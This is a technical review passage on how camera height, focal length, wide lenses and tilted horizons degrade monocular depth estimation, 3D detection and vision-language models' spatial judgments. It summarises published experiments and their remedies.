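*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested three newer models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash) on rendered scenes of simple shapes on a flat floor. One question was whether an object would fit through the gap between two others. In one scene, the cube is 1.12 units wide and would fit easily through the 1.85-unit gap. Because the cube is nearer the camera, however, it spans 132 pixels in the image and the gap spans only 60. All three models answered that the cube would not fit.

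Across five relations, the picture's appearance suggested the right answer for exactly half of the statements and was misleading for the other half. With reasoning set to low, the three models were 18 to 37 percentage points less accurate on the misleading statements. For two of the relations, the misleading statements also involved hidden contacts or borderline angles, which complicates the comparison. Excluding those two relations, the difference was 7 to 29 points. On misleading statements about fit, GPT-5.5 was right only 33% of the time at the low setting and 57% at the high one.

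On CV-Bench's photographs, the three models were 10 to 22 points less accurate at judging which of two objects was closer when the lower object was the farther one. Dan's rendered scenes can't test height as a cue to distance, because the lower object was the closer one in every such question.

Dan gave the models the same scenes in other forms to find where the failure occurred. When the models received the objects' floor coordinates and an exact definition of each relation, they answered 99% to 100% of the questions correctly. They could therefore reason about the layout when given the coordinates, and their errors arose in converting positions in the image to positions on the floor, as the ground-plane rule does.

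The overhead maps that the models drew support this. Dan compared the objects' spread in depth with their spread in width on each map, scaled so that a correct map scores 1. On the medium-difficulty scenes, a map that copied positions from the picture would score 0.61. GPT-5.5's maps scored 0.61, Gemini's 0.63 and Opus 5.5's 0.83. All three models mostly placed the objects in the right order of depth but compressed the distances between them.

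In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, adding a depth map raised the share of physically correct answers from 25% to 33%, but also raised the share that followed the picture from 57% to 65%. Adding a second view from a better position raised correct answers to 51%. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on such cases almost eliminated answers that followed the picture, but the model then declined to answer 86% of the questions and answered only 14% correctly.

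A second view can help only if the model relates it correctly to the first, which VLMs also struggle to do. In *Lost in Space?*, Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs how the camera had moved between two pictures. The best model, GPT-5, scored 0.66, compared with 0.91 for people. When the camera only rolled, GPT-5 scored 0.46, no better than guessing.

VLMs show a different weakness when they estimate distances in metres. In *Consistent Yet Wrong*, Bhat and Yamasaki (2026) asked VLMs for the distance between two marked regions as the camera moved around them. Many of the answers stayed the same, as the true distance did, but they were wrong. Stable answers across viewpoints are therefore not evidence that a model has recovered the geometry, because a model that gave the same common distance for every picture would be just as stable.

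## Changes of camera height, focal length and lens

The ground-plane rule, which converts an object's position below the horizon into a distance, needs the right camera height and focal length. Developers often train a network with one camera and then use it with another. The new camera may be lower than a car's, as on a delivery robot, or higher, as on a truck, and its lens may show a wider or narrower view.

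### A detector moved to a robot or a truck

A monocular 3D detector takes a single picture and estimates the position, size and direction of a 3D box around each vehicle. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained such detectors at one camera height and tested them at others. They used CARLA, a driving simulator, because no public dataset of real driving covers many heights. They placed the training camera 1.51 m above the road to match nuScenes, a real driving dataset. They trained on 25,000 pictures from one simulated town and tested on 5,000 from another, with the camera up to 0.70 m lower, as on a small robot, or up to 0.76 m higher, as on a truck.

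The score is average precision, which rises with the share of vehicles found and falls with false detections. A predicted box counts as correct if the volume it shares with the true box is at least 70% of the total volume the two boxes cover. The table shows the results for GUP Net, an established detector.

| | 0.70 m lower | Training height | 0.76 m higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, 70% overlap required | 9.5% | 53.8% | 7.2% |
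| Score, 50% overlap required | 41.7% | 76.5% | 41.0% |
| Score if trained at the test height, 70% overlap | 71.0% | 53.8% | 62.3% |
| Average depth error | +0.53 m | +0.03 m | −0.63 m |

Detectors trained at the new heights scored higher than the one trained at car height, so the pictures from those heights were not harder in themselves. Kumar and colleagues could not fully explain the higher scores. Raising the camera leaves fewer vehicles hidden behind others, but lowering it does not.

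Average depth errors of about half a metre are large enough to reduce the overlap between predicted and true boxes considerably. A 4 m box displaced by 0.7 m along its length shares 3.3 m with the true box out of a total of 4.7 m, an overlap of 70%. Many of the detector's boxes fell just short of the required overlap, which is why the scores recovered so much when the requirement was 50%.

To find the source of the errors, Kumar and colleagues replaced parts of each predicted box with the true values and scored the detector again.

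| Replaced with the true value | 0.70 m lower | Training height | 0.76 m higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5% | 53.8% | 7.2% |
| Length, width and height | 10.3% | 56.2% | 7.2% |
| Vertical position | 13.6% | 59.6% | 10.7% |
| Sideways position | 16.0% | 62.2% | 12.7% |
| Depth | 34.8% | 70.0% | 39.0% |
| All three position values | 65.4% | 82.4% | 80.7% |

Depth is the largest single source of error. How much of the loss it explains depends on the overlap criterion, because correct depths also raise the score at the training height. Correct depths narrow the gap between the raised camera and the training height only from 47 points to 31 at 70% overlap, but from 36 points to 6 at 50% overlap. Depth error may also cause some of the error in the other two position values, since detectors usually locate a box by following the line of sight through a pixel out to the predicted depth.

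### Why the estimates shrink when the camera rises

Kumar and colleagues derive the direction of the error from a simple model of the detector. Let y be the number of pixels between the horizon and the centre of an object below it. The model assumes that the predicted depth falls in a straight line from a maximum at the horizon to a minimum at the bottom edge of the picture:

predicted depth = z_max − β · y

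Here β is the number of metres the prediction drops per pixel. Raising the camera by ΔH leaves the object's depth Z unchanged, but every point on the object is now ΔH further below the camera. By the projection formula, its image moves down by f · ΔH / Z pixels. The detector still applies the line it learned at the old height, so its prediction changes by

−β · f · ΔH / Z

If the predictions were right on average before the camera moved, this is the average error. It is negative when the camera rises and positive when the camera drops, which matches the measurements.

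The derivation gives the correct sign for the depth error but overestimates its size. With a focal length of 1000 pixels and a predicted depth that falls from 60 m at the horizon to 5 m at the bottom edge, 450 pixels below, β is 0.122 m per pixel. When the camera rises by 0.76 m, a car 20 m away moves down by 38 pixels, and its predicted depth falls by 4.6 m. A detector that applied the ground-plane rule with the old height of 1.5 m would make an even larger error, placing the car at 20 × 1.5 / 2.26 = 13.3 m. GUP Net's average error was only 0.63 m, so it probably also relied on other evidence, such as the apparent size of the cars.

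The straight line also misrepresents distant objects. Its error shrinks with distance, to 2.3 m for a car at 40 m, whereas the ground-plane rule with an outdated camera height is always off by the same percentage of the distance, which is 13.5 m at 40 m.

### What happens when the detector knows the new height

An obvious remedy is to give the detector the new camera height and let it calculate depth from the ground-plane rule. Kumar and colleagues expect this to produce the opposite error, with depths too large when the camera rises. Their proof starts correctly. Let y now be the distance in pixels from the horizon to the ground-contact point before the move, and H the old height. After the move, the contact point is f · ΔH / Z pixels lower, so the rule gives

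depth = (H + ΔH) / (y / f + ΔH / Z)

They then argue that ΔH / Z is close to zero because the change in height is small compared with the distance. Dropping that term gives Z + f · ΔH / y, which is too large whenever ΔH is positive.

But the term that remains in the denominator is just as small. Since y = f · H / Z, the quantity y / f equals H / Z. For a car 20 m away it is 1.5 / 20 = 0.075, and the dropped term is 0.76 / 20 = 0.038, about half as much. The ratio is the same at every distance. With both terms, the formula becomes

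depth = (H + ΔH) / (H / Z + ΔH / Z) = Z

If the contact point is located exactly and the height is correct, the rule gives the true depth. The shortened formula gives the car's depth as 30 m instead of 20 m.

Yet a version of the detector that used only ground-based depth showed the predicted trend, though much more weakly. It overestimated depth by 0.55 m on average with the raised camera and underestimated it by 0.80 m with the lowered one. On flat ground, with camera height and focal length known, the error can come only from the contact point. The detector predicts that point from the object's centre, the height of its outline in the image and a learned correction, and it learned all of these at one camera height.

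Suppose the predicted contact point moves by only a fraction k of the true shift. The estimate is then

depth = Z · (H + ΔH) / (H + k · ΔH)

If k is 1, the depth is correct. If k is 0, the predicted contact point hasn't moved and the formula gives Z · (1 + ΔH / H), the same result as the flawed proof. Dropping the term therefore assumes that the detector doesn't respond to the object's shift in the image. For a car at 20 m and a focal length of 1000 pixels, the measured overestimate of 0.55 m requires a k of about 0.92, so the predicted point would be only 3 pixels short of a 38-pixel shift.

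Random errors in the contact point would not produce this pattern. Depth is inversely proportional to y, so random errors raise the average depth estimate, especially when y is small, as it is with a low camera. However, the measured depths were too small with a low camera. A systematic bias in the contact point towards its usual position in training fits both signs of the depth error. Comparing predicted with true contact points at each camera height could test this directly.

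### Averaging two opposite errors

The detector by Kumar and colleagues averages the regressed depth, which is predicted directly from the image, and the ground-based depth. When the camera rises, the regressed depth is too small because the network interprets the new position as if the camera were still at its old height. The ground-based depth is too large because the formula combines the new height with a contact point that is still partly in its old place. These opposite errors happened to be similar in size in these tests, so the average depth error fell to less than 0.1 m at both extremes.

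| Score, 70% overlap required | 0.70 m lower | Training height | 0.76 m higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressed depth only | 9.5% | 53.8% | 7.2% |
| Ground-based depth only | 1.0% | 26.6% | 5.4% |
| Average of two separately trained detectors | 12.9% | 47.7% | 18.4% |
| Average within one detector | 19.5% | 55.7% | 27.3% |
| Learned weights instead of a plain average | 8.3% | 56.5% | 9.5% |

The last row shows the problem with training at a single height. Regressed depth is the better estimate at that height, so a network that learns how to weight the two estimates gives the other little weight and loses nearly all the benefit of combining them at new heights. The plain average works because its weights are fixed, not fitted to the training data.

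Averaging removes a shared bias but leaves the errors that vary from car to car, and the scores remain far below the 62% to 71% achieved by detectors trained at the right height. The biases also may not cancel elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues note that they do not fully cancel for distant objects, although none of the detectors performed well beyond 30 m.

Two alternatives helped less. UniDrive, a method by Li and colleagues (2025), warps each picture as if it were taken from the original camera height, assuming every object is 50 m away. But raising the camera by 0.76 m moves a point at 50 m by 15 pixels and one at 10 m by 76, so no single warp fits both. UniDrive scored 10.7% with the lowered camera and 5.5% with the raised one. Choosing the best assumed distance for the dataset increased the raised-camera score to 12.3%. The other alternative, adding training pictures from the lower height,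 improved results at that height but not at the raised height, which was still outside the training range.

On images from real cameras, correcting for camera height helped little. Kumar and colleagues trained GUP Net on nuScenes and tested it on CODa, which a robot recorded on a university campus with its camera 0.75 m above the ground. At 50% overlap, the model's score for cars was 18.4% on nuScenes and 0.02% on CODa. Averaging the depths to correct for height raised the CODa score only to 0.3% and lowered the nuScenes score to 14.8%. Training on CODa itself gave 28.6%. The datasets also differ in their cameras, surroundings and mix of objects, so it is unknown how much of the drop on CODa was due to height.

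### Camera placement in driving systems

In a doctoral thesis, Pineiro Monteagudo reports that camera mounting positions vary much more in data from Verizon Connect, which serves commercial vehicle fleets, than in standard benchmarks. Driving systems often combine images from several cameras into one overhead map that marks the ground each vehicle occupies. To build this map, a network needs each camera's position and orientation.

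In *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues (2023) tested two networks that draw bird's-eye-view maps, using a single front camera to keep the results easy to interpret. Lift Splat Shoot uses the camera's position, orientation and focal length to calculate where each image feature belongs in space. Cross View Transformers (CVT) receives the same numbers as an extra input and has to learn how to use them. In the CARLA simulator, Klinghoffer and colleagues varied the camera's pitch and yaw by up to 20 degrees and its height by up to 76 cm.

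Lift Splat Shoot and CVT both lost accuracy quickly under some camera changes, but not all. Lift Splat Shoot handled changes of height fairly well because it adds up all features above the same patch of ground, so errors in their vertical position matter little. When the camera turned left or right, Lift Splat Shoot's map was mostly correct but rotated by the same angle, and rotating it back fixed the error. No such correction exists for changes of pitch or height. CVT had learned to ignore the camera parameters because they never changed in the simulated training data.

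Klinghoffer and colleagues then trained CVT on real pictures from 43 drives and tested it in a more realistic simulator. They scored it by how much the predicted and true vehicle regions overlapped, as in the segmentation test of image features. With the camera in its original position, the score was 17.0%.

| Change to the camera | Correct new camera numbers | Old camera numbers | Trained on synthesised views |
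|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch −10° | 1.4% | 7.8% | 16.5% |
| Pitch −5° | 3.7% | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Pitch +5° | 1.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| 1.5 m along the viewing axis | 1.7% | 15.6% | 17.4% |
| 0.2 m in height | 9.4% | 17.5% | 17.7% |
| 0.8 m in height | 0.3% | 17.0% | 21.4% |

CVT did much better with the wrong camera parameters than with the right ones. The parameters varied slightly between calibrations in the real training data, so CVT had learned to use them, but it had never received values like the new ones. When the camera's position changed, nearly all of the drop in performance came from the unfamiliar parameters and very little from the unfamiliar images. When its pitch changed, the images mattered too. By contrast, giving the detectors of Kumar and colleagues a description of each pixel's line of sight barely improved their scores at new camera heights, because that description had been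 the same for every training image.

The last column of the table shows the results of a remedy tested by Klinghoffer and colleagues. They estimated the depth of each training picture, projected the picture onto the resulting 3D surface and rendered it from the new camera position. The vehicles' 3D positions were already known, so they did not need relabeling. Training on a mixture of original and rendered pictures raised the score by 14.7 points on average, to about the level for an unmoved camera. Converting a quarter or half of the pictures worked better than converting all of them, presumably because the renderings have flaws. The figures slightly overstate the benefit, because each is the best of three mixtures, chosen by test score.

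Klinghoffer and colleagues also trained one network on several views. Half of the pictures came from the original camera position, and a sixth came from each of three new views, with the camera pitched by 5 degrees, moved 1.5 m along its axis or raised by 0.2 m. The network scored 20.6% on these three new views and 17.8% on the other three, which were not in its training set. In the recognition experiments with cars and viewing directions, variety in the training set also improved results on combinations the network had never seen.

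### The same picture through a longer lens

A change of focal length affects every distance in the picture. In the KITTI example, a 1.5 m tall car 20 m from a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels was 54 pixels tall and touched the road 59.4 pixels below the horizon. With a focal length of 1440 pixels, the same car at 40 m has the same height in the picture (1440 × 1.5 / 40 = 54 pixels) and touches the road at the same distance below the horizon (1440 × 1.65 / 40 = 59.4 pixels).

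A network that has learned from the first camera will therefore estimate 20 m in both cases, whether it uses the car's size or its position. Comparing the two cues can reveal that a camera has pitched, but it doesn't help here because both give the same wrong distance. The only remaining cue is the perspective within the object. Seen from behind, the front of a 4 m long car appears 83% as large as its rear at 20 m, and 91% as large at 40 m. That difference is easy to miss when the whole car is 54 pixels tall.

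Training on pictures from many cameras makes distance errors worse if the network has no information about which camera took each picture. Nearly identical pictures can then have labels of 20 m and 40 m, and training with squared error pushes the output towards 30 m, which is wrong for both. The two kinds of solution Liu and colleagues describe are giving the network the camera's focal length as an input and converting all the data to one standard camera.

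The standard-camera method, which the depth network Metric3D uses, rescales the labels. Guo, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Any Camera*, give the rule for a standard focal length f_s:

standard depth = Z · f_s / f

With a standard focal length of 720 pixels, the car photographed at 40 m through the longer lens gets a training label of 40 × 720 / 1440 = 20 m, the same as the identical car in the other picture. The labels no longer conflict, so the network can learn a single relation between size and depth. At test time, the developer multiplies the network's output by f / f_s to recover the real 40 m. Leaving the label at 40 m and shrinking the picture to half its width has the same effect but loses some detail.

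Both versions require the focal length, and any error in it changes every distance proportionally, so a value 10% too high makes every distance 10% too large. When the focal length is unknown, the network has to estimate it from the picture. In *UniDepth* (Piccinelli et al., 2024), one part of the network predicts the camera parameters and another uses that prediction to estimate depth.

More recent networks go further and predict a ray for every pixel, meaning the direction from which the pixel receives its light. For an ordinary camera and a pixel at (x, y), measured from the centre of the image, the ray is

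r = (x, y, f) / √(x² + y² + f²)

and the point in space is P = d · r, where d is the distance along the ray. *OmniPoint* (2026) uses this form and gives a reason for it. A network that outputs the three coordinates of each point directly has to learn the projection of every type of camera along with the shape of the scene. With rays, a change of lens affects only r, and the scene is in d.

### Fisheye and panoramic pictures

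Ray directions matter most for very wide lenses. In an ordinary picture taken at focal length f, a point at an angle θ from the viewing axis appears at a distance f · tan θ from the centre. This distance is 1.7 f at 60 degrees and 5.7 f at 80 degrees, and grows without limit as the angle approaches 90. A fisheye lens compresses the edges, typically placing the point at about f · θ, with θ in radians, which is only 1.4 f at 80 degrees. This compression turns straight edges in the scene into curves. A panorama usually covers all 360 degrees, with columns representing directions around the camera and rows representing angles above or below the horizon. Objects appear stretched sideways towards the top and bottom, to twice their width at 60 degrees from the horizon.

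Depth measured along the viewing axis (Z) also stops being useful at wide angles. An object 10 m away and 80 degrees off the axis has a Z of 1.7 m. At 90 degrees Z is zero, and behind the camera it is negative. Many networks output the logarithm or the inverse of Z, and both are undefined when Z is zero. Distance along the ray avoids this problem because it is positive in every direction.

Guo and colleagues asked whether a network could learn to handle these pictures from ordinary photographs alone. They converted each training photograph into a patch of a panorama, placed according to the camera's pitch. Photographs from a level camera went near the horizon, where there is little distortion, while those from a camera pointing steeply up or down went in strongly stretched regions. This exposed the network to distortions otherwise found only in real panoramas. They also randomly varied the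 pitch by up to about 10 degrees, scaled the pictures to cover similar angles and trained at three resolutions.

They compared the result with other networks on two sets of indoor panoramas (Matterport3D and Pano3D) and two sets of fisheye pictures, one taken indoors (ScanNet++) and one from a car (KITTI-360). None of the networks had trained on these datasets.

| AbsRel | Matterport3D | Pano3D | ScanNet++ | KITTI-360 |
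|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDepth | 0.765 | 0.789 | 0.497 | 0.294 |
| Metric3Dv2 | 0.292 | 0.307 | 0.223 | 0.200 |
| iDisc with a standard camera | 0.276 | 0.266 | 0.271 | 0.160 |
| iDisc with Depth Any Camera | 0.156 | 0.139 | 0.132 | 0.156 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same network design and training pictures. The new method roughly halved the error in the three indoor tests but made almost no difference on the road. Guo and colleagues offer two reasons for the road result. The cameras in the outdoor training data stayed within about 10 degrees of a fixed pitch, compared with 75 degrees in their most varied indoor set, so few patches landed in the stretched regions. The laser measurements in KITTI-360 are also concentrated in the less distorted parts of the picture, where the older method already works.

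Guo and colleagues' tests with parts of their method removed support the first reason. When they trained the full method on only the most varied indoor set, its error on Pano3D was 0.173. The error rose to 0.242 when the patches no longer followed the camera's pitch. It rose about as much, to 0.244, when they trained at only one resolution, and more, to 0.261, when they didn't equalise the angles that the pictures covered. Part of the difficulty with wide pictures therefore does not come from bent lines.

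*UniK3D* (Piccinelli, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2025) predicts the rays instead of converting the pictures. The network describes the rays with 15 coefficients, which combine smooth functions on a sphere, and a few numbers for the centre and width of the view, so the same output can describe an ordinary lens, a fisheye or a panorama. In early experiments, the predicted views were too narrow, even though the training data included wide lenses. Most of the training pictures came from narrow lenses, and the network drifted towards them in its estimates, much as depth estimates drift towards common distances. Showing the wide pictures more often did not solve the problem.

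Piccinelli and colleagues solved this problem by replacing absolute error, which favours the median of the plausible angles, with a loss that favours the 70th percentile and so pushes the rays outwards. They also found that the network made poor use of the camera's rays even when given the true ones. To prevent this, they supplied the true rays early in training and gradually replaced them with the network's own predictions.

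They tested the network on 13 datasets it hadn't trained on. The table gives the share of pixels whose predicted depth, after alignment with a scale and a shift, is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

| | Under 90° | Under 90°, with added distortion | Over 120° | Panoramas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | 92.4% | 88.9% | 48.7% | 11.3% |
| Depth Pro | 87.4% | 80.6% | 64.5% | 31.8% |
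| UniDepth | 94.9% | 94.0% | 68.6% | 33.0% |
| UniK3D | 96.1% | 97.3% | 91.2% | 81.4% |

Networks that perform almost equally well on ordinary pictures differ enormously on wide ones. The panorama scores exaggerate the difference in ability, because the older networks output only positive depths and so can't represent anything behind the camera. The paper also reports its own result as 81.4% in the table but 71.2% in the text. Guo and colleagues trained only on ordinary photographs, whereas UniK3D's training data included wide and panoramic pictures.

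To isolate the effect of the output format, Piccinelli and colleagues trained four small versions of the network on identical data and scored their reconstructed 3D points out of 100. On panoramas, the version with an ordinary camera model and depth along the camera's axis scored 5.9. Switching to distance along the ray raised the score to 10.1, switching to flexible rays while keeping depth raised it to 10.9, and making both changes raised it to 53.8. On narrow pictures with added distortion, however, the version with both changes scored 35.0, below the 42.1 for flexible rays with ordinary depth, because distances along rays are more sensitive to small errors in the angles. The new loss and the gradual replacement of the true rays raised the score of the version with both changes to 44.6.

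## Images with a tilted horizon

Because camera roll leaves every depth unchanged, the correct depth map simply turns with the picture. Let R stand for turning a picture by some angle and F for a depth network. A network that handled roll perfectly would satisfy

F(R(image)) = R(F(image))

at every angle. A training set of level photographs doesn't reward a network for this property, and most current depth networks lack it.

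### How level photographs are

Tang and colleagues estimated the roll of 20,000 pictures from SA-1B, a collection of 11 million varied photographs. Most were close to level, with a long tail of larger angles. Nobody had recorded the true roll, so they trained a small network to estimate it. At first they assumed that every training photograph was level, turned each one by a known angle and trained the network to output that angle. On test pictures turned by up to 90 degrees, the best network from this stage was wrong by 45.7 degrees on average, slightly worse than the 45 degrees that always answering "level" would give. They then discarded the half of the training pictures with the largest errors, because they suspected that many of these had not been level to begin with, and trained again. The average error fell to 25.9 degrees.

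Errors that large make the exact shape of the distribution uncertain. The first estimates also had a small peak near 90 degrees, which Tang and colleagues attribute to photographs saved sideways. They rotated every picture with an estimated roll above 45 degrees by a quarter turn before computing the final distribution, so it contains no larger angles. The network may also underestimate roll because it was trained on the assumption that most photographs are level. Still, Tang and colleagues looked through the pictures in the tail and confirmed that they were tilted. Chen and colleagues also describe the public datasets in their benchmark as almost entirely upright.

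### Turning test photographs digitally

Tang and colleagues rotated the images in five test sets by random angles within fixed ranges, and aligned each prediction with a scale and a shift before scoring it. The table gives the absolute relative error (AbsRel) of Depth Anything V2 on each set. The last two rows give averages over all the images for Depth Anything V2 and for Marigold, a depth network built on an image generator.

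| AbsRel | Level | 0–15° | 0–45° | 0–90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIODE (indoor and outdoor) | 0.245 | 0.250 | 0.257 | 0.268 |
| ScanNet (indoor) | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.078 |
| ETH3D (indoor and outdoor) | 0.043 | 0.051 | 0.065 | 0.075 |
| KITTI (driving) | 0.077 | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| NYUv2 (indoor) | 0.044 | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.069 |
| All images, Depth Anything V2 | 0.096 | 0.109 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
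| All images, Marigold | 0.130 | 0.146 | 0.171 | 0.200 |

Depth Anything V2's average error rises by 32% when images are tilted, but the increase varies widely between datasets. The error nearly doubles on ScanNet but changes little on DIODE, which accounts for more than half of the average error on level images.

KITTI differs in that almost all of the increase is already present in the smallest range. A network that Tang and colleagues trained on rotated pictures shows the same jump, from 0.083 to 0.119, so a lack of rotated training pictures is unlikely to be the cause. A more likely cause is how the pictures are prepared. A rotated picture needs a larger upright frame to hold it, and the network then shrinks that frame until its shorter side is 560 pixels long. KITTI pictures are more than three times as wide as they are high, so a 15-degree rotation shrinks the objects in them to about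 55% of their former size, compared with 76% in a 4:3 picture. Shrinkage can't be the whole explanation, though, because it is much stronger at 45 degrees and the error hardly rises further. Without KITTI, the average for Depth Anything V2 still rises from 0.101 to 0.130.

As a control, Tang and colleagues also cropped each rotated picture to the original number of pixels. The errors were slightly smaller but grew with roll in the same way. When they grouped the results into 15-degree steps of roll, the error rose up to about 60 degrees and fell near 90. They attribute the fall partly to sideways photographs in the training data, which would give a network some examples at that angle. A quarter turn also needs no larger frame, which could explain some of the fall, so the fall is weaker evidence about training than it seems.

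PromptDA receives a coarse map of measured depth along with the picture, so it depends less on inferring the layout of the scene from the picture. In one example, its output was still blurred around the legs of a table when the picture was strongly rotated. This suggests that roll also impairs how networks extract fine detail, although the loss of resolution could have the same effect.

### Cameras that were rolled during recording

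The two side cameras on Chen and colleagues' rig had a median roll of 50 degrees, compared with 5 degrees for the front camera, so their recordings included tilted images without digital rotation. In the same scenes, the median ratio of the side cameras' error to the front camera's was 2.14 for VGGT-Ω, 2.16 for MoGe-3 (the best specialised depth network in the benchmark) and 2.28 for UniDepthV2. The side cameras had the larger error in at least 18 of 19 scenes. MoGe-3's AbsRel was 9.8% for images with less than 15 degrees of roll, 22.1% for those between 45 and 60 degrees, and 23.5% for those between 60 and 90 degrees.

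VGGT-Ω had the lowest error at large roll, 16.8% between 60 and 90 degrees, compared with 23.5% to 31.6% for MoGe-3, UniDepthV2 and Depth Anything 3. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be because VGGT-Ω was trained on more varied camera orientations. Wang and colleagues randomly rotated frames by multiples of 90 degrees when training it on unannotated videos. They also show a drone video in which the camera rolls as it approaches a tower. Depth Anything 3 reconstructed several copies of the tower, while VGGT-Ω's reconstruction was consistent. But VGGT-Ω's error still doubled between the front and side cameras, and MoGe-3's rose by almost the same proportion. VGGT-Ω is also more accurate on this rig's upright pictures, which accounts for part of its advantage at large roll.

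The problem persisted with video, where all 15 models that covered every clip had larger errors on side-camera clips than on front-camera clips. The side-camera errors were 1.1 to 2.7 times as large (median 1.7). The two models with the smallest ratios were already inaccurate on the front-camera clips, with errors of 35% and 40%. Only one walk has clips from both kinds of camera, so differences between places also affect these ratios.

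Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when eight models estimated the cameras' positions and orientations. The score is the share of image pairs for which the estimated rotation and direction of movement are both within a given angle of the truth, averaged over limits up to 5 degrees. VGGT-Ω scored 0.250 on pairs of front pictures and 0.124 on pairs with one picture from each side camera. Across the eight models, scores on the front pairs were 1.6 to 7.4 times as high. But pictures from different side cameras overlap very little, which makes the task harder at any roll. Pairs from the same side camera, which share their roll and show similar content, scored in between.

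### Evidence for a gravity prior

Chen and colleagues conclude that current models have learned to expect the ground at the bottom of the picture and the sky at the top. Their recordings alone can't establish this, because the side cameras also point up and sideways, so façades, ceilings and sky fill much of their view. The front camera points 25 degrees downwards and captures plenty of ground. Sorting the pictures by roll doesn't separate these factors, since nearly all the pictures with large roll come from the side cameras. Rotating the side pictures upright by their known roll and rerunning the networks would show how much of the error comes from roll.

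Unlike the handheld rig, digital rotation keeps the scene exactly the same, but it leaves empty corners to fill or crop and shrinks the picture's contents. Because the two designs don't share these weaknesses, the larger errors in both are good evidence that roll itself makes the models less accurate. The size of the effect is less certain. Depth Anything V2's error rose by 9% to 86% across the five sets with digital rotation, so roll could account for anything from a small part to most of the doubling on the handheld rig.

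A simulator avoids both problems, because it can render the same route through a building with the camera level or rolled. In *Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation of Untextured Indoor Rotated Scenes*, Keltjens, van Dijk and de Croon (2021) did this with a simulated drone. They trained the same network on four versions of the route, each with 18,000 images. In the versions where the camera rotated, its angles followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 degrees.

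| Training images | AbsRel, level test images | AbsRel, pitched and rolled test images |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.316 | 0.725 |
| Roll only | 0.309 | 0.474 |
| Pitch only | 0.313 | 0.346 |
| Pitch and roll | 0.305 | 0.320 |

The error of the network trained on level images more than doubled when the camera rotated. Training on rotated images removed nearly all of that increase, so the rotated images were not much harder in themselves. On images with roll alone, the level-trained network's error grew steadily with the angle, equally in both directions. Pitch mattered more than roll in this experiment, as the ground-plane rule would suggest, because pitch moves the whole horizon up or down while roll leaves its height at the centre of the picture unchanged. The result supports the mechanism, but the network was small and learned from a single building, so the experiment does not show how large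 the effect is in current networks.

*Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) also used rendering to isolate roll, in a test of the original VGGT. VGGT had to estimate how a virtual camera had turned relative to a 3D model, in steps of 30 degrees. It was right for every turn to the left or right and for pitch up to 90 degrees, but wrong for most rolls beyond 30 degrees. Its wrong answers were mirrored about an axis, which the paper attributes to the upright scenes in VGGT's training data.

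A gravity prior should not only increase a network's errors but also bias its predicted scene towards level. Van Dijk and de Croon found this bias in their 2019 road test, where the road in all four networks' predictions rolled less than the camera had. Tang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues measured the size of current networks' errors on rolled pictures, but not their direction. The evidence is therefore strong that today's networks depend on upright pictures, but weaker that an expected position of the ground is the whole reason.

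### Training on rotated pictures

Tang and colleagues compared remedies on a network they had trained to reproduce the output of Depth Anything V2 on 200,000 photographs. For random rotation, they turned each photograph and its target depth map together by up to 90 degrees in either direction, so training directly rewarded F(R(image)) = R(F(image)). They also cropped the photographs at random to keep the network from inferring the angle from the borders, and left 10% of the photographs unrotated.

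| AbsRel, all images | Level | 0–15° | 0–45° | 0–90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| Random rotation in training | 0.104 | 0.111 | 0.114 | 0.119 |
| Levelling the picture first | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.110 | 0.112 |
| Both, plus auxiliary tasks | 0.099 | 0.103 | 0.104 | 0.106 |

Random rotation removed a little under half of the increase in error at 0–90 degrees but slightly worsened results on level images. Tang and colleagues suspect that rotated images are a poor match for DINOv2, the image network underlying their model, because it was trained without them. Keltjens and colleagues saw no such decline in the simulator, where the angles were smaller and the rotated images had no artificial borders.

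Rotating an image by exactly 90 degrees avoids borders and shrinkage. *Long-tail Internet photo reconstruction* (2026) applied these rotations with a probability of 0.2 when training VGGT and a similar network on internet photographs. Wang and colleagues also used them to train VGGT-Ω. They didn't test the rotations separately, but the part of the training that included them lowered the average error of the reconstructed 3D points from 0.073 to 0.070. However, 90-degree rotations never produce a diagonal horizon like the one at the rig's median roll of 50 degrees.

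A full panorama records every direction, so a developer can rotate it about all three axes and always get a complete, geometrically correct image. *PanoVGGT* (2026) does this in training. Rotating an ordinary photograph this way works only for small angles, because larger rotations bring parts of the scene that the camera never recorded into the frame.

### Levelling the picture first

The alternative to random rotation is to estimate the roll, turn the image upright, run an unchanged depth network and rotate the result back. In tests by Tang and colleagues, this gave lower average errors than random rotation but added 15 milliseconds per image. The advantage came mainly from KITTI; on the other four datasets, the average errors for rolls of 0–90 degrees were 0.118 with levelling and 0.120 with random rotation.

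Levelling pictures tilted by between 0 and 15 degrees raised the error on four of the five datasets, including from 0.053 to 0.059 on ScanNet. The average improved only because KITTI's error fell from 0.118 to 0.080. This is as one would expect if the error in the estimated roll was often larger than the tilt itself. On level pictures, the scores with and without levelling are identical to the last digit on all five datasets, which suggests that Tang and colleagues skipped the step there. If so, the table leaves out any error added by wrongly rotating pictures that were already level.

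Digital tests also overstate how well levelling works, because turning a digitally rotated picture back by the right angle recovers the original photograph. Levelling a picture from a physically rolled camera leaves a slanted rectangle with empty corners. Cropping it to an upright 4:3 frame keeps 68% of the area after a roll of 10 degrees and only 36% after 50 degrees.

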